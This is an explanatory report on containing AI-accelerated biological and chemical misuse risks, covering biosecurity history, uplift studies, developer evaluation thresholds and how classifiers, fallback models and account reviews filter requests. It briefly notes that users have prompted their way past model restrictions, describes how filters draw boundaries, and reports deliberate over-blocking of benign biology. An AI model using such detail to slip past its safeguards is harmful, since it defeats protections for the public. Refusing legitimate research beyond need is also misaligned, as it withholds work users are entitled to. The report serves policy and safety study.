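# Containing dual-use risks from AI-accelerated research: developer measures and collective institutions

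## Dual-use research and the ways to contain it

Knowledge, tools or research are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that knowledge of the atomic nucleus can lead to a source of energy or to a devastating weapon. In biology, the ability to build a virus from its genetic sequence helps laboratories develop vaccines, but it could also help someone start an outbreak.

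Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this kind of research riskier by speeding it up. AI systems now suggest drug candidates, design proteins and advise on experiments, and some of that help would also be useful to someone who wanted a biological or chemical weapon. Specialists use "uplift" to mean the increase in such a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI system. A company can restrict its own system but can't control what a DNA supplier sells or a rival releases, and much of the debate about containment is over how much risk that leaves.

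Secrecy is poorly suited to biology. Guerra (2026) notes in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that atomic-age policymakers treated nuclear designs as classified from the moment they were created, whereas most biological research exists to benefit society. Restricting access to its data could slow life-saving science.

Biosecurity is protection against deliberate misuse of biology, and biosafety is protection against accidents with it. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually minor, and misuse as rarer but often more severe. In practice the two kinds of protection overlap a good deal. For example, a register of who may open a freezer keeps out both thieves and untrained staff. GovAI also worries about a grey zone of hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories, whose intentions are harmless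 or unclear and whose numbers AI may increase.

### Oversight before AI

Biologists focused first on preventing accidents. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues publicly asked other scientists to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, because nobody knew whether an altered bacterium might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on how work could resume. They decided to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, using sealed laboratories and host bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They put off some experiments altogether. The organisers left biological warfare off the agenda.

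The purely voluntary phase was short. Asilomar had relied on a small field whose members largely knew one another and wanted to keep working. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines that institutions had to follow as a condition of its funding.

Research rules began to address deliberate misuse mainly after anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The Patriot Act of that year limited who could handle listed pathogens. The Fink report, published by a committee of the US National Academies in 2004, named seven kinds of experiment that should trigger a review. US government policies of 2012 and 2014 turned the idea into a procedure for "dual-use research of concern". A researcher flagged a project that involved a listed agent and might produce one of seven worrying results, a committee at the institution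 assessed it, and the institution agreed with the funder on a plan to reduce the risk. The policies were again enforced through public funding, so they didn't cover institutions that took none. The procedure also depended on scientists recognising and reporting the danger in their own work.

*Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes this line of American policy, from the Patriot Act to a recent executive order and a bill for a central review board, for relying on a static model of risk built around pathogens, samples and access to laboratories. It adds that the order left key terms undefined, and that some researchers have abandoned promising work or taken it abroad, while others word their grant proposals vaguely to escape review. AI makes the first problem more serious, because someone working with an AI model may not need a pathogen,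 a laboratory or a grant until quite late in a project, and a review committee may have nothing to examine before then.

### Two classes of AI tool

The most widely used account of what AI adds comes from *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), which distinguishes large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, from biological design tools. Large language models have since grown into general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, which handle many kinds of task, including biology. Biological design tools are specialised models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules. Sandbrink argues that general-purpose models mainly lower the skill a person needs to cause harm, while design tools may increase the worst harm that anyone could do.

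The case for the first half is historical. Past weapons programmes often failed because they lacked know-how rather than documents. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a trained virologist and relevant written protocols, but its biological work still failed. Sandbrink thinks this was most likely because the cult lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written protocols leave out. A model that answers follow-up questions and helps to troubleshoot might supply some of that skill. Sandbrink considered it an open question whether text could replace enough of it for a person with little laboratory experience.

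He also describes how a chatbot could lead more people to attempt a biological weapon, even if its advice is poor, by making such a weapon look attainable. More attempts would raise the chance that one succeeds. He notes that Al-Qaeda made a serious attempt at a biological weapon only after US officials had spoken publicly about the danger of bioterrorism.

At the other end of the range, design tools chiefly helped people who were already capable, because using them well in 2023 took skill in both molecular biology and computing. The fear is that these tools could eventually help such people create pathogens worse than anything in nature, or weapons predictable enough to interest governments. States have mostly found biological weapons too erratic. The United States never included those it developed in the 1960s in its war plans, partly because they might have harmed friendly troops. AI can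 help design toxic chemicals too, but biology dominates the subject because a poison does not spread from person to person, which limits the damage it can do.

Distinguishing general-purpose models from design tools helped policymakers identify whom to deal with. A handful of rich companies trained the leading general-purpose models and could decide who used them and for what. Design tools came from scattered academic groups as well as companies, and most were free to download. But Sandbrink conceded that, even then, open alternatives to the best language models were often only a few months behind.

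Sandbrink also expected the line between general-purpose models and specialised tools to blur, and AI agents have done so. An agent is a general-purpose model that carries out a chain of steps by itself, using other software. If it can operate a design tool for someone who lacks the skill to use one, it both lowers the barrier and raises the ceiling for that person. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have been studying this route. It also notes that in August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in drug development. Sandbrink assigned this kind of design work to specialised tools, and Anthropic keeps it out of general access in its most capable model.

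The line between Sandbrink's two classes has blurred less for viruses. In September 2026, Guerra still described agents operating virus-design tools as a future possibility and judged that AI models could not yet design viruses that infect humans. The two classes are still a fair guide to who controls a tool, but they have become a poorer guide to who can use one.

### From idea to harm

A person who wants to use biology as a weapon has to find information, choose a design, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. Each step is a chance to intervene. An August 2026 RAND report by Guerra and colleagues builds on this idea and proposes nine measures. In Owens's summary, they serve four functions: managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring people from trying. The table matches the main means of containment to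 the five steps.

| Step | Means of containment | Who can apply it | RAND function it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Filters on general-purpose models; fuller access for vetted users only | AI companies | Managing information |
| Design | Limits on access to design tools and to the most sensitive datasets | Tool developers, universities, database operators | Managing information |
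| Materials | Checks on DNA orders and on sales of synthesis equipment | Suppliers, legislators | Disrupting access to materials |
| Laboratory work | Institutional review, biosafety rules, intelligence and police work | Institutions, funders, governments | Detecting misuse |
| Release | Early warning of outbreaks, tracing of their source, rapid vaccines and treatment | Health agencies, governments | Deterring misuse |

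The rows simplify what happens in practice. Detection can happen at any step, and it improves when different parties share information. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes RAND's case for pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, each of which might not recognize a threat from its own records alone. A strange chatbot conversation or a strange DNA order means little by itself, but both from one person in the same month would be more concerning.

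Deterrence relies on what happens after a release, but it has to work before an attacker takes the first step. Guerra describes two routes. If investigators can trace an engineered outbreak to its maker, a would-be attacker has to expect to be caught. If health services can contain the outbreak quickly, the attack achieves little, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Denial works only if people have seen the response succeed, so a fast vaccine effort against a natural Ebola outbreak also serves as a warning to would-be attackers. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall and McQuade, 2026) expresses the same idea in its title and gives the tracing of attacks its own chapter, alongside prevention, detection and response.

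According to ScholarPeer, RAND argues for many layers of safeguards because different attackers stop for different reasons. The report sorts attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and life sciences nearly match those of the United States. Cutting off information and materials may block a lone person with little training, but it will mostly fail against a state, which has its own scientists and suppliers. States are easier to deter, however, because they have something to lose. Ideologically driven groups tend to be fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. Sandbrink argued similarly in 2023 that access controls suit less sophisticated users, and that skilled ones either already have legitimate access or can get around the restrictions.

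The RAND report proposes a defence but offers no experimental evidence that it works. It deals only with events about ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, and concentrates on preventing a release. A chemical attack, or a poisoning that harmed dozens of people, would fall far below that threshold. Guerra also acknowledges gaps in the defence, since some people can grow biological material without a commercial supplier, some need no AI to design a pathogen, and users have used prompts to get around the restrictions on even well-guarded models. There is nonetheless near-consensus on layering defences, and the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts it consulted also converged on defences spread across both AI and biology.

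Synthetic DNA gets special attention because so many routes to misuse depend on it. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls it the highest-leverage chokepoint at present. The difficulty of laboratory work also limits misuse. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford reported that they had used AI to create new viruses, which infect bacteria and not people. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) stresses how much manual work such research still takes, and Guerra notes that an elite team with excellent equipment had to design, test and refine hundreds of candidates. It is less clear how long that barrier will last. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes laboratories, trained staff and equipment as real but weakening obstacles to misuse.

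### From one company to many parties

The means of containment also differ in how many parties have to agree. A developer measure is a restriction that a company places on its own model, so only that company has to agree. The company can adopt or drop the measure in days, and it covers only that company's model.

Everything beyond that involves a collective institution, meaning a rule, standard or body that binds or coordinates several parties. The lightest form is industry agreement. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has published a shared list of safeguards against biological misuse, and the same document says that society-wide measures have to complement the technical ones. Such a list helps only companies that already want to act. National law can bind unwilling companies within one country, but the Belfer Center describes American safeguards for the most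 advanced models as mostly voluntary, unstandardised and exposed to competitive pressure.

International institutions, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, have the widest reach and take the longest to build. Guerra considers them necessary because access controls that cover only half the globe will not work, and singles out China as the partner the United States most needs. The RAND analysis also supports international cooperation. According to ScholarPeer, several of the measures it covers would be less effective if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to put in place.

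Most real arrangements fall somewhere in between, as Asilomar did once a funder made its recommendations conditions of funding. Guerra reports that in June 2026 the heads of all the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to screening DNA orders. Their companies do not sell DNA, so they were backing a control that only suppliers can apply and only legislators can make compulsory. The Belfer Center wants government-licensed private auditors to enforce safeguards on AI models against outcomes that government defines. GovAI would require biosafety certification for access to models with high-risk biological abilities. A company could still decide whom to let in, but it would rely on a certificate that someone else has to issue and check.

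## How tools for drug discovery help attackers, and by how much

How strict these controls should be depends on how much AI speeds up useful research and how much the same systems would help an attacker. The benefit is easier to measure because a laboratory can make an AI-designed protein and test whether it works. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent experiment with a weapon, so researchers have to estimate the harm using harmless substitutes.

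### What AI now does for biomedical research

Much of the recent evidence concerns binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a target in the body and blocking or activating it. Designing a new binder has traditionally taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which two of the company's models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, designed binders for 15 targets with almost no human help. The models decided where on each target to aim, generated candidates with publicly available design tools, and picked the designs worth making. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, produced and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound to them.

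The hit rate, or share of designs that bind, ran from 22.6% to 35.1% depending on the model and the setup. Anthropic gives 10 to 15% as typical for protein design today. Mythos Preview did best when it worked on one target at a time. On a target from an earlier open competition held by Adaptyv Bio, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the competition entries. But none of 90 designs bound to a large, smooth bacterial protein, and Anthropic couldn't explain why Mythos Preview failed on an inflammation target where Opus 4.8, the weaker model overall, succeeded.

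Human expertise did enter at the start. Anthropic wrote the working knowledge of a design campaign into a single long prompt, according to the experiment's technical report, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026). The models also had up to 12,500 hours on high-end processors when they worked on all the targets together. So the experiment is good evidence that a model can carry out an expert's plan, and weaker evidence that a beginner with a one-line request would get the same result. Hit rates are still rising, though, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, reached nearly 50% across 12 targets.

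OpenAI tried a different approach in November 2026. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design proteins through reasoning and code instead of using a specialised design model. GPT-6.2 designed small binders for five human proteins, and OpenAI's partner Onava tested them in the laboratory. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) showed evidence of binding.

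Specialised tools still supplied the amino-acid sequences for those binders and chose which ones to test, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The site also reported that RFdiffusion, a well-known specialised model, had a 19% success rate in its original paper. OpenAI's models did better at altering proteins that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are very small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. For five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 reworked fragments still attached to their targets. On a computer benchmark for building proteins around a required structural feature, 43.7% of designs from an unreleased OpenAI model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

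The two companies' hit rates aren't directly comparable, because Claude ran specialised design tools throughout, GPT-6.2 worked out the shapes itself, and the sets of targets only partly overlapped. Anthropic calls a strong binder just the first step towards a drug-like molecule, and says that many delays in drug development come from policy and operations, which better science won't fix.

AI may save more time on routine work. In the same announcement, Anthropic describes giving Claude Opus 5, which anyone can use, the raw instrument files from a laboratory's check on a chemical sample. The model returned analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report took four days from the first measurement, mostly because samples wait in a queue. This was one sample, but chemists must run this kind of check on every compound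 they make.

### Why benefit and harm are hard to separate

If an AI company tried to prevent harm by having its models refuse dangerous topics, it would also block medical research that needs those topics. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash and working from them towards a pill that lowers it safely. A request for help with either project could sound a lot like a request for help with a weapon, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to exploit the resemblance.

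Drug-design software can help attackers because it has to recognise toxic molecules in order to avoid them. MegaSyn, software from the small American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, proposes new molecules and scores them with models that predict how each would act in the body. It normally rewards a useful effect and penalises toxicity. In 2022, the company's researchers reported that they had set it to reward toxicity instead, for a Swiss conference on how new technology affects chemical and biological weapons. In less than six hours, it produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than those weapons.

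The researchers in the MegaSyn exercise designed the molecules on a computer but made none of them, so nobody knows how many would be as poisonous as predicted, or how many a chemist could practically make. Containment is difficult because removing the knowledge of toxicity from the company's software would also make it worse at designing safe drugs.

The same is true of advice on laboratory work. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind models are general-purpose models with extra training in the life sciences, available only to approved organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), its published account of the model's abilities and risks, lists one test of laboratory problem-solving as a measure of benefit and another as a measure of risk. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored higher on both than GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI built it from, with 63.2% against 55.8% on the benefit test and 53.3% against 44.1%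 on the risk test. OpenAI had trained it for beneficial research, but a model that can work out why a scientist's experiment failed can presumably do the same for an attacker.

### Measuring uplift

A chatbot that repeats a textbook adds little if the user could have found the textbook anyway. Good uplift studies therefore compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet.

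*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed early attempts to measure how much language models help attackers. In a 2023 exercise, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. The organisers concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but the exercise had no comparison group. In a 2024 RAND study of 45 people, those who had a language model and the internet did not write significantly better plans than those who had the internet alone. OpenAI got a similar result that year with 100 people, half of whom had biology PhDs. Anthropic also reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 in 2024, but did not fully report its methods or statistics. The contractor Gryphon Scientific took part in all three 2024 studies, so they were not fully independent of one another.

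These studies dealt with information and planning. In February 2026, two research groups published more demanding studies of novices and came to different conclusions.

#### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI helped novices substantially. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, or SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of hard, computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one coding or design task, either with or without AI. The AI users could consult several leading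 models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high. On a test of practical virology problems, novices averaged 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts averaged 22%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may make the novices look better than they were. The AI models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were not using them well.

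Only ten people in the study answered the written questions, which made up six of the eight sets of problems. On a long virology design task, AI made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because every participant had received the key scientific paper beforehand, although a mistake in the task instructions and some refusals by the models also made the result harder to interpret. If they are right about the paper, much of AI's advantage on the other tasks came from finding the right knowledge.

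#### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory and found a much smaller effect. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks, ranging from accurate pipetting to growing cells and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks were a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave safety training but did not teach the techniques or say which materials to use.

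Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group showed some signs of an advantage. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

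The trial was too small for tasks this hard. When planning it, the researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few people finished in either group that the researchers later calculated they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from these models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

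#### What could reconcile the results

Neither the choice of models nor their safeguards can explain the difference. Both groups of researchers used much the same models. The laboratory trial ran with the developers' safety classifiers turned off, which should have made AI more useful there. In the computer study, where the models kept their safeguards, about 90% of AI users gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards.

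More likely, the studies measured different abilities. Someone answering a question can copy down a correct answer without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the instruction by hand, notice when something looks wrong and work out what to ask next. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users became less confident in the models, while those without access became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

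Errors also matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because a wrong choice early in an experiment can ruin everything that follows. Even with AI, the novices in the computer study were wrong about four times in five, and when they said they were completely confident, they were right about 45% of the time. For example, when participants in Hong and colleagues' study had to assemble DNA, the models frequently gave them incorrect sequences and materials, so the AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

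The laboratory novices may also have been bad at using AI. They had four hours of training with it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which counts against this explanation, at least for that task.

The results are compatible, since AI could greatly improve a beginner's knowledge while only slightly improving what they can do. But both studies tested models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case for newer models.

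### GPT-Rosalind's scores and the November designs

Human trials take months, so developers mostly rely on automated tests to decide how dangerous a new model is. OpenAI sorts models by two thresholds. "High" means roughly that a model could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. "Critical" means it could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without people. In June 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High but not Critical, based on six tests. The table also gives scores for GPT-5.5 and for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computing power to answer.

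| What the test measures | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Threshold OpenAI set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% | None given |
| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures, which takes hands-on knowledge | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% | None given |
| Knowledge relevant to biological threats | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% | None given |
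| Solving practical virology problems | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% | None given |
| Picking out the protein that binds | 3.13% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Designing DNA that binds strongly to gene-controlling proteins, compared with a free tool | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% | 80% |

The extra biology training clearly helped with unpublished procedures, but on most of the other tests the three models scored within a few points of one another. OpenAI explains that it did not train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology or on creating biological threats.

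A score of 3.13% on the protein-picking test looks very reassuring against a threshold of 50%, but it needs some explanation. The model must pick which of five similar proteins binds to a target, and it can use a computer and a web browser. All five were designed to bind to the same spot, and a widely used prediction tool rated each very likely to bind, but laboratory experiments showed that only one does. OpenAI reasons that success on this test would show expert knowledge beyond what design tools already provide. It chose 50% because errors compound over a project. If four steps each work half the time, all four will succeed only about 6% of the time.

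The test's setup makes the low score less reassuring. A person who knew that exactly one of the five proteins worked could guess it a fifth of the time. OpenAI didn't tell the model how many to pick, so it could fail by choosing too many or too few, and the score probably reflects that as well as ignorance of biochemistry. OpenAI also chose the proteins to be as hard to tell apart as possible. The result is good evidence that the model couldn't replace a laboratory test, but it doesn't show that the model would be useless to someone with access to a laboratory.

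The November results also suggest that a threshold based on picking the right protein first time is a poor guide to what a model can achieve with repeated attempts. A designer who can have dozens of proteins made doesn't need to know in advance which one will work. At a hit rate of 10.9%, a batch of 20 designs would contain at least one binder about 90% of the time if every design had the same independent chance. In reality some targets are much harder than others, but GPT-6.2 got hits on all five. These results don't contradict the June score, because GPT-6.2 is newer than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and had help from specialised tools.

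Repeated attempts cost money, however, and somebody has to make and test the proteins. A low hit rate therefore shifts some of the difficulty from design to obtaining materials and doing laboratory work, which suppliers and institutions may notice. The November results themselves are also limited evidence of danger. Nobody was trying to make anything harmful, and a protein that binds to a target would need much more work to become a weapon, just as it would to become a medicine.

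OpenAI may have had its own doubts about the protein-picking test. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (OpenAI, October 2026) omits it from the list of evaluations but includes other tests of predicting how proteins behave.

### How large is the risk?

Peppin and colleagues made the fullest sceptical case at the end of 2024. They concluded that the evidence didn't support popular fears about AI and biological weapons, and that the harm was more a future risk than an immediate threat. They mainly objected that researchers kept testing what models knew about biology and paid too little attention to the equipment, materials, laboratory and practical skill an attacker also needs. They cited an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They also doubted that biological design tools were dangerous, describing them as brittle, short of relevant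 data and difficult to use without expertise.

Parts of this argument are out of date, because general-purpose models can now run design tools and get working proteins from them. The part about laboratory work has held up better. Peppin and colleagues asked for studies that looked beyond access to information, and when Hong and colleagues ran one, AI made no clear difference to whether participants finished the tasks. Their trial also left out some of the difficulty of a real project, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks.

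In the laboratory trial, however, more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells. This was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher, because it depends on the tacit knowledge that Sandbrink thought Aum Shinrikyo had lacked. The result should worry the sceptics, because some practical skills may be a weaker barrier than people assumed, with or without AI.

Anthropic reached a much more worrying conclusion in August 2026, when it said its assessments showed that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities that the person could not find anywhere else. In response, the company blocked almost all biology questions when it launched the model, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. But it didn't publish the test results with the announcement, so readers can't tell whether the tests involved novices or experts, or included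 any laboratory work. That makes the finding hard to weigh against a randomised trial with published methods, even though the trial tested much older models.

There is independent evidence that recent models help skilled people. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers an OpenAI model released to a limited group of organisations in June 2026. With OpenAI's content filters disabled, the model scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, including 68% on a test of niche biology that only a handful of specialists know. It also rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, recovering 82% of the original performance on average. SecureBio's scientists found that it helped them meaningfully with dual-use tasks, although they still had to supply judgement that it lacked.

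Much of the dispute is therefore about which attackers AI would help, and by how much. The best evidence for a small effect comes from beginners, who struggle with laboratory work whatever advice they get. Anthropic, by contrast, points to a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. An AI model could speed up a state's work without teaching anyone basic technique. But states need help least, and no public study has measured how much faster they would work with AI. A small group with some scientific training may be the most worrying case, because it could have enough skill to use good advice but not enough to succeed without it. Neither of the 2026 studies of novices tested such people.

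So far there is less evidence that models can invent new kinds of threat. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed. They kept their prompts simple and open-ended, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. The experts concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. Two testers using basic prompts can't establish what a determined expert would get out of the model. OpenAI also had an outside group, Sequitur Research, test in simulation how much of a several-week laboratory project the model could carry out by itself. The company said it did not yet have even an indicative threshold for a concerning result.

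## How a company filters a general-purpose model

Companies test a model for dangerous abilities to decide how tightly to restrict it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a safety framework that defines levels of dangerous ability and the precautions for each. Once a model reaches a level, or the company can't rule out that it has, the company switches on filters that check requests and answers. It refuses flagged requests or passes them to a weaker model, and it reviews suspicious accounts and bans some. The company that sells the model makes all of these decisions.

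### From test result to safeguard

Anthropic's framework has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. OpenAI's High level similarly covers helping novices create known threats, and its Critical level covers helping experts create new ones. Google calls its levels "critical capability levels" and sets an early warning below each, so that the company can act on a test result before a model reaches the level itself.

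All three companies have taken precautions before they were sure a model was dangerous enough to need them. OpenAI first treated a model as High for biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, and said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early warning for chemical and biological weapons, and it added safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different filters, states that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and Anthropic treats this model as if it does.

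The system card also gives some of the details that Anthropic left out when it referred to "significant uplift" in its August announcement. The human tests mostly involved scientists with doctorates, and nobody made anything. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from an exercise with a beneficial goal. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists scored higher than all three teams with specialists in plant disease. This suggests the model made up for missing expertise, but with only six teams, two unusually good generalists could have produced the same result. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working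 days without AI, but this was a guess because no teams worked without AI for comparison.

Other results suggested that the model had not reached CB-2. It rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it accepted flawed plans even after identifying the flaws. When five teams used it to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

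Anthropic then restricted research biology even though it had judged the model to be below the CB-2 threshold. It already ran a narrow filter against bioweapons requests on its recent models, and could have argued that a model below CB-2 needed nothing more. The threshold prompted a discussion, but the company decided the outcome at its own discretion. It chose caution this time, but a company under commercial pressure could use the same discretion to decide the other way.

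Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty, and kept the same biology safeguards. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of that decision, recommends that the company develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger human studies and commission independent risk assessments. According to the review, the newest known automated CB-2 test dated from May 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.8.

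### How the filter handles a request

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks what users ask the main model and what the model answers. Anthropic first writes rules for what to restrict and what to allow, which it calls the classifier's constitution. Its staff use the rules to develop training data, train the classifier on that data, and check that it still catches harmful material.

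The hard part of filtering is deciding where to draw the boundary. Anthropic sorts biology content into material that is clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely benign or clearly benign. Its classifier blocks everything harmful or dual-use that it recognises. It also deliberately blocks some very likely benign material as a safety margin, because classifiers make mistakes near any boundary. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but also stops more harmless ones.

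OpenAI described a two-stage filter in 2025. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower model that can reason about context then decides whether an answer is dangerous enough to block. This saves money because most conversations aren't about biology and never reach the slower model. It also means the filter need not block an answer just because a word like "virus" appears.

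Anthropic's newer filters usually reroute a flagged request instead of refusing it. This rerouting is called a fallback. On Claude's website and apps, an Opus model answers in Fable's place, and the user sees a notice saying so. A false alarm therefore does much less harm, because a student whose question about cells trips the filter still gets a good answer. Developers who build Claude into their own software get a refusal with a reason attached, unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

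A fallback only reduces risk if the second model is less dangerous than the first. Opus 5, which now answers flagged biology questions, is weaker at biology than Fable 5, but Anthropic treats it as having CB-1 capabilities too. The narrow filter against weapons requests therefore still matters after rerouting. It is supposed to stop a novice from getting help with a known weapon, while the broad filter on Fable withholds help with advanced research.

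Some misuse shows up only across many requests, so the company also has to look at accounts over time. One of Anthropic's regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models lists monitoring after the event, controls on who is exempt from the filters, and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Investigators can ban an account, and the owner can appeal. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. Wrongful bans are therefore common enough to need a working appeals process, though these figures cover every kind of misuse and don't include a separate count of biologists who lost access by mistake.

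### Claude Fable 5, from June to November 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic said it no longer relied on the narrow filter because it was worried about well-resourced groups doing highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the new model did better than specialised protein models at predicting which altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task.

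Requests on most biology and chemistry topics went to Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next-best model. The company reported that all its new filters together, including those for cybersecurity, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average is a poor guide to any one user's experience, since a biologist might hardly reach Fable at all and a programmer might never notice the biology filter.

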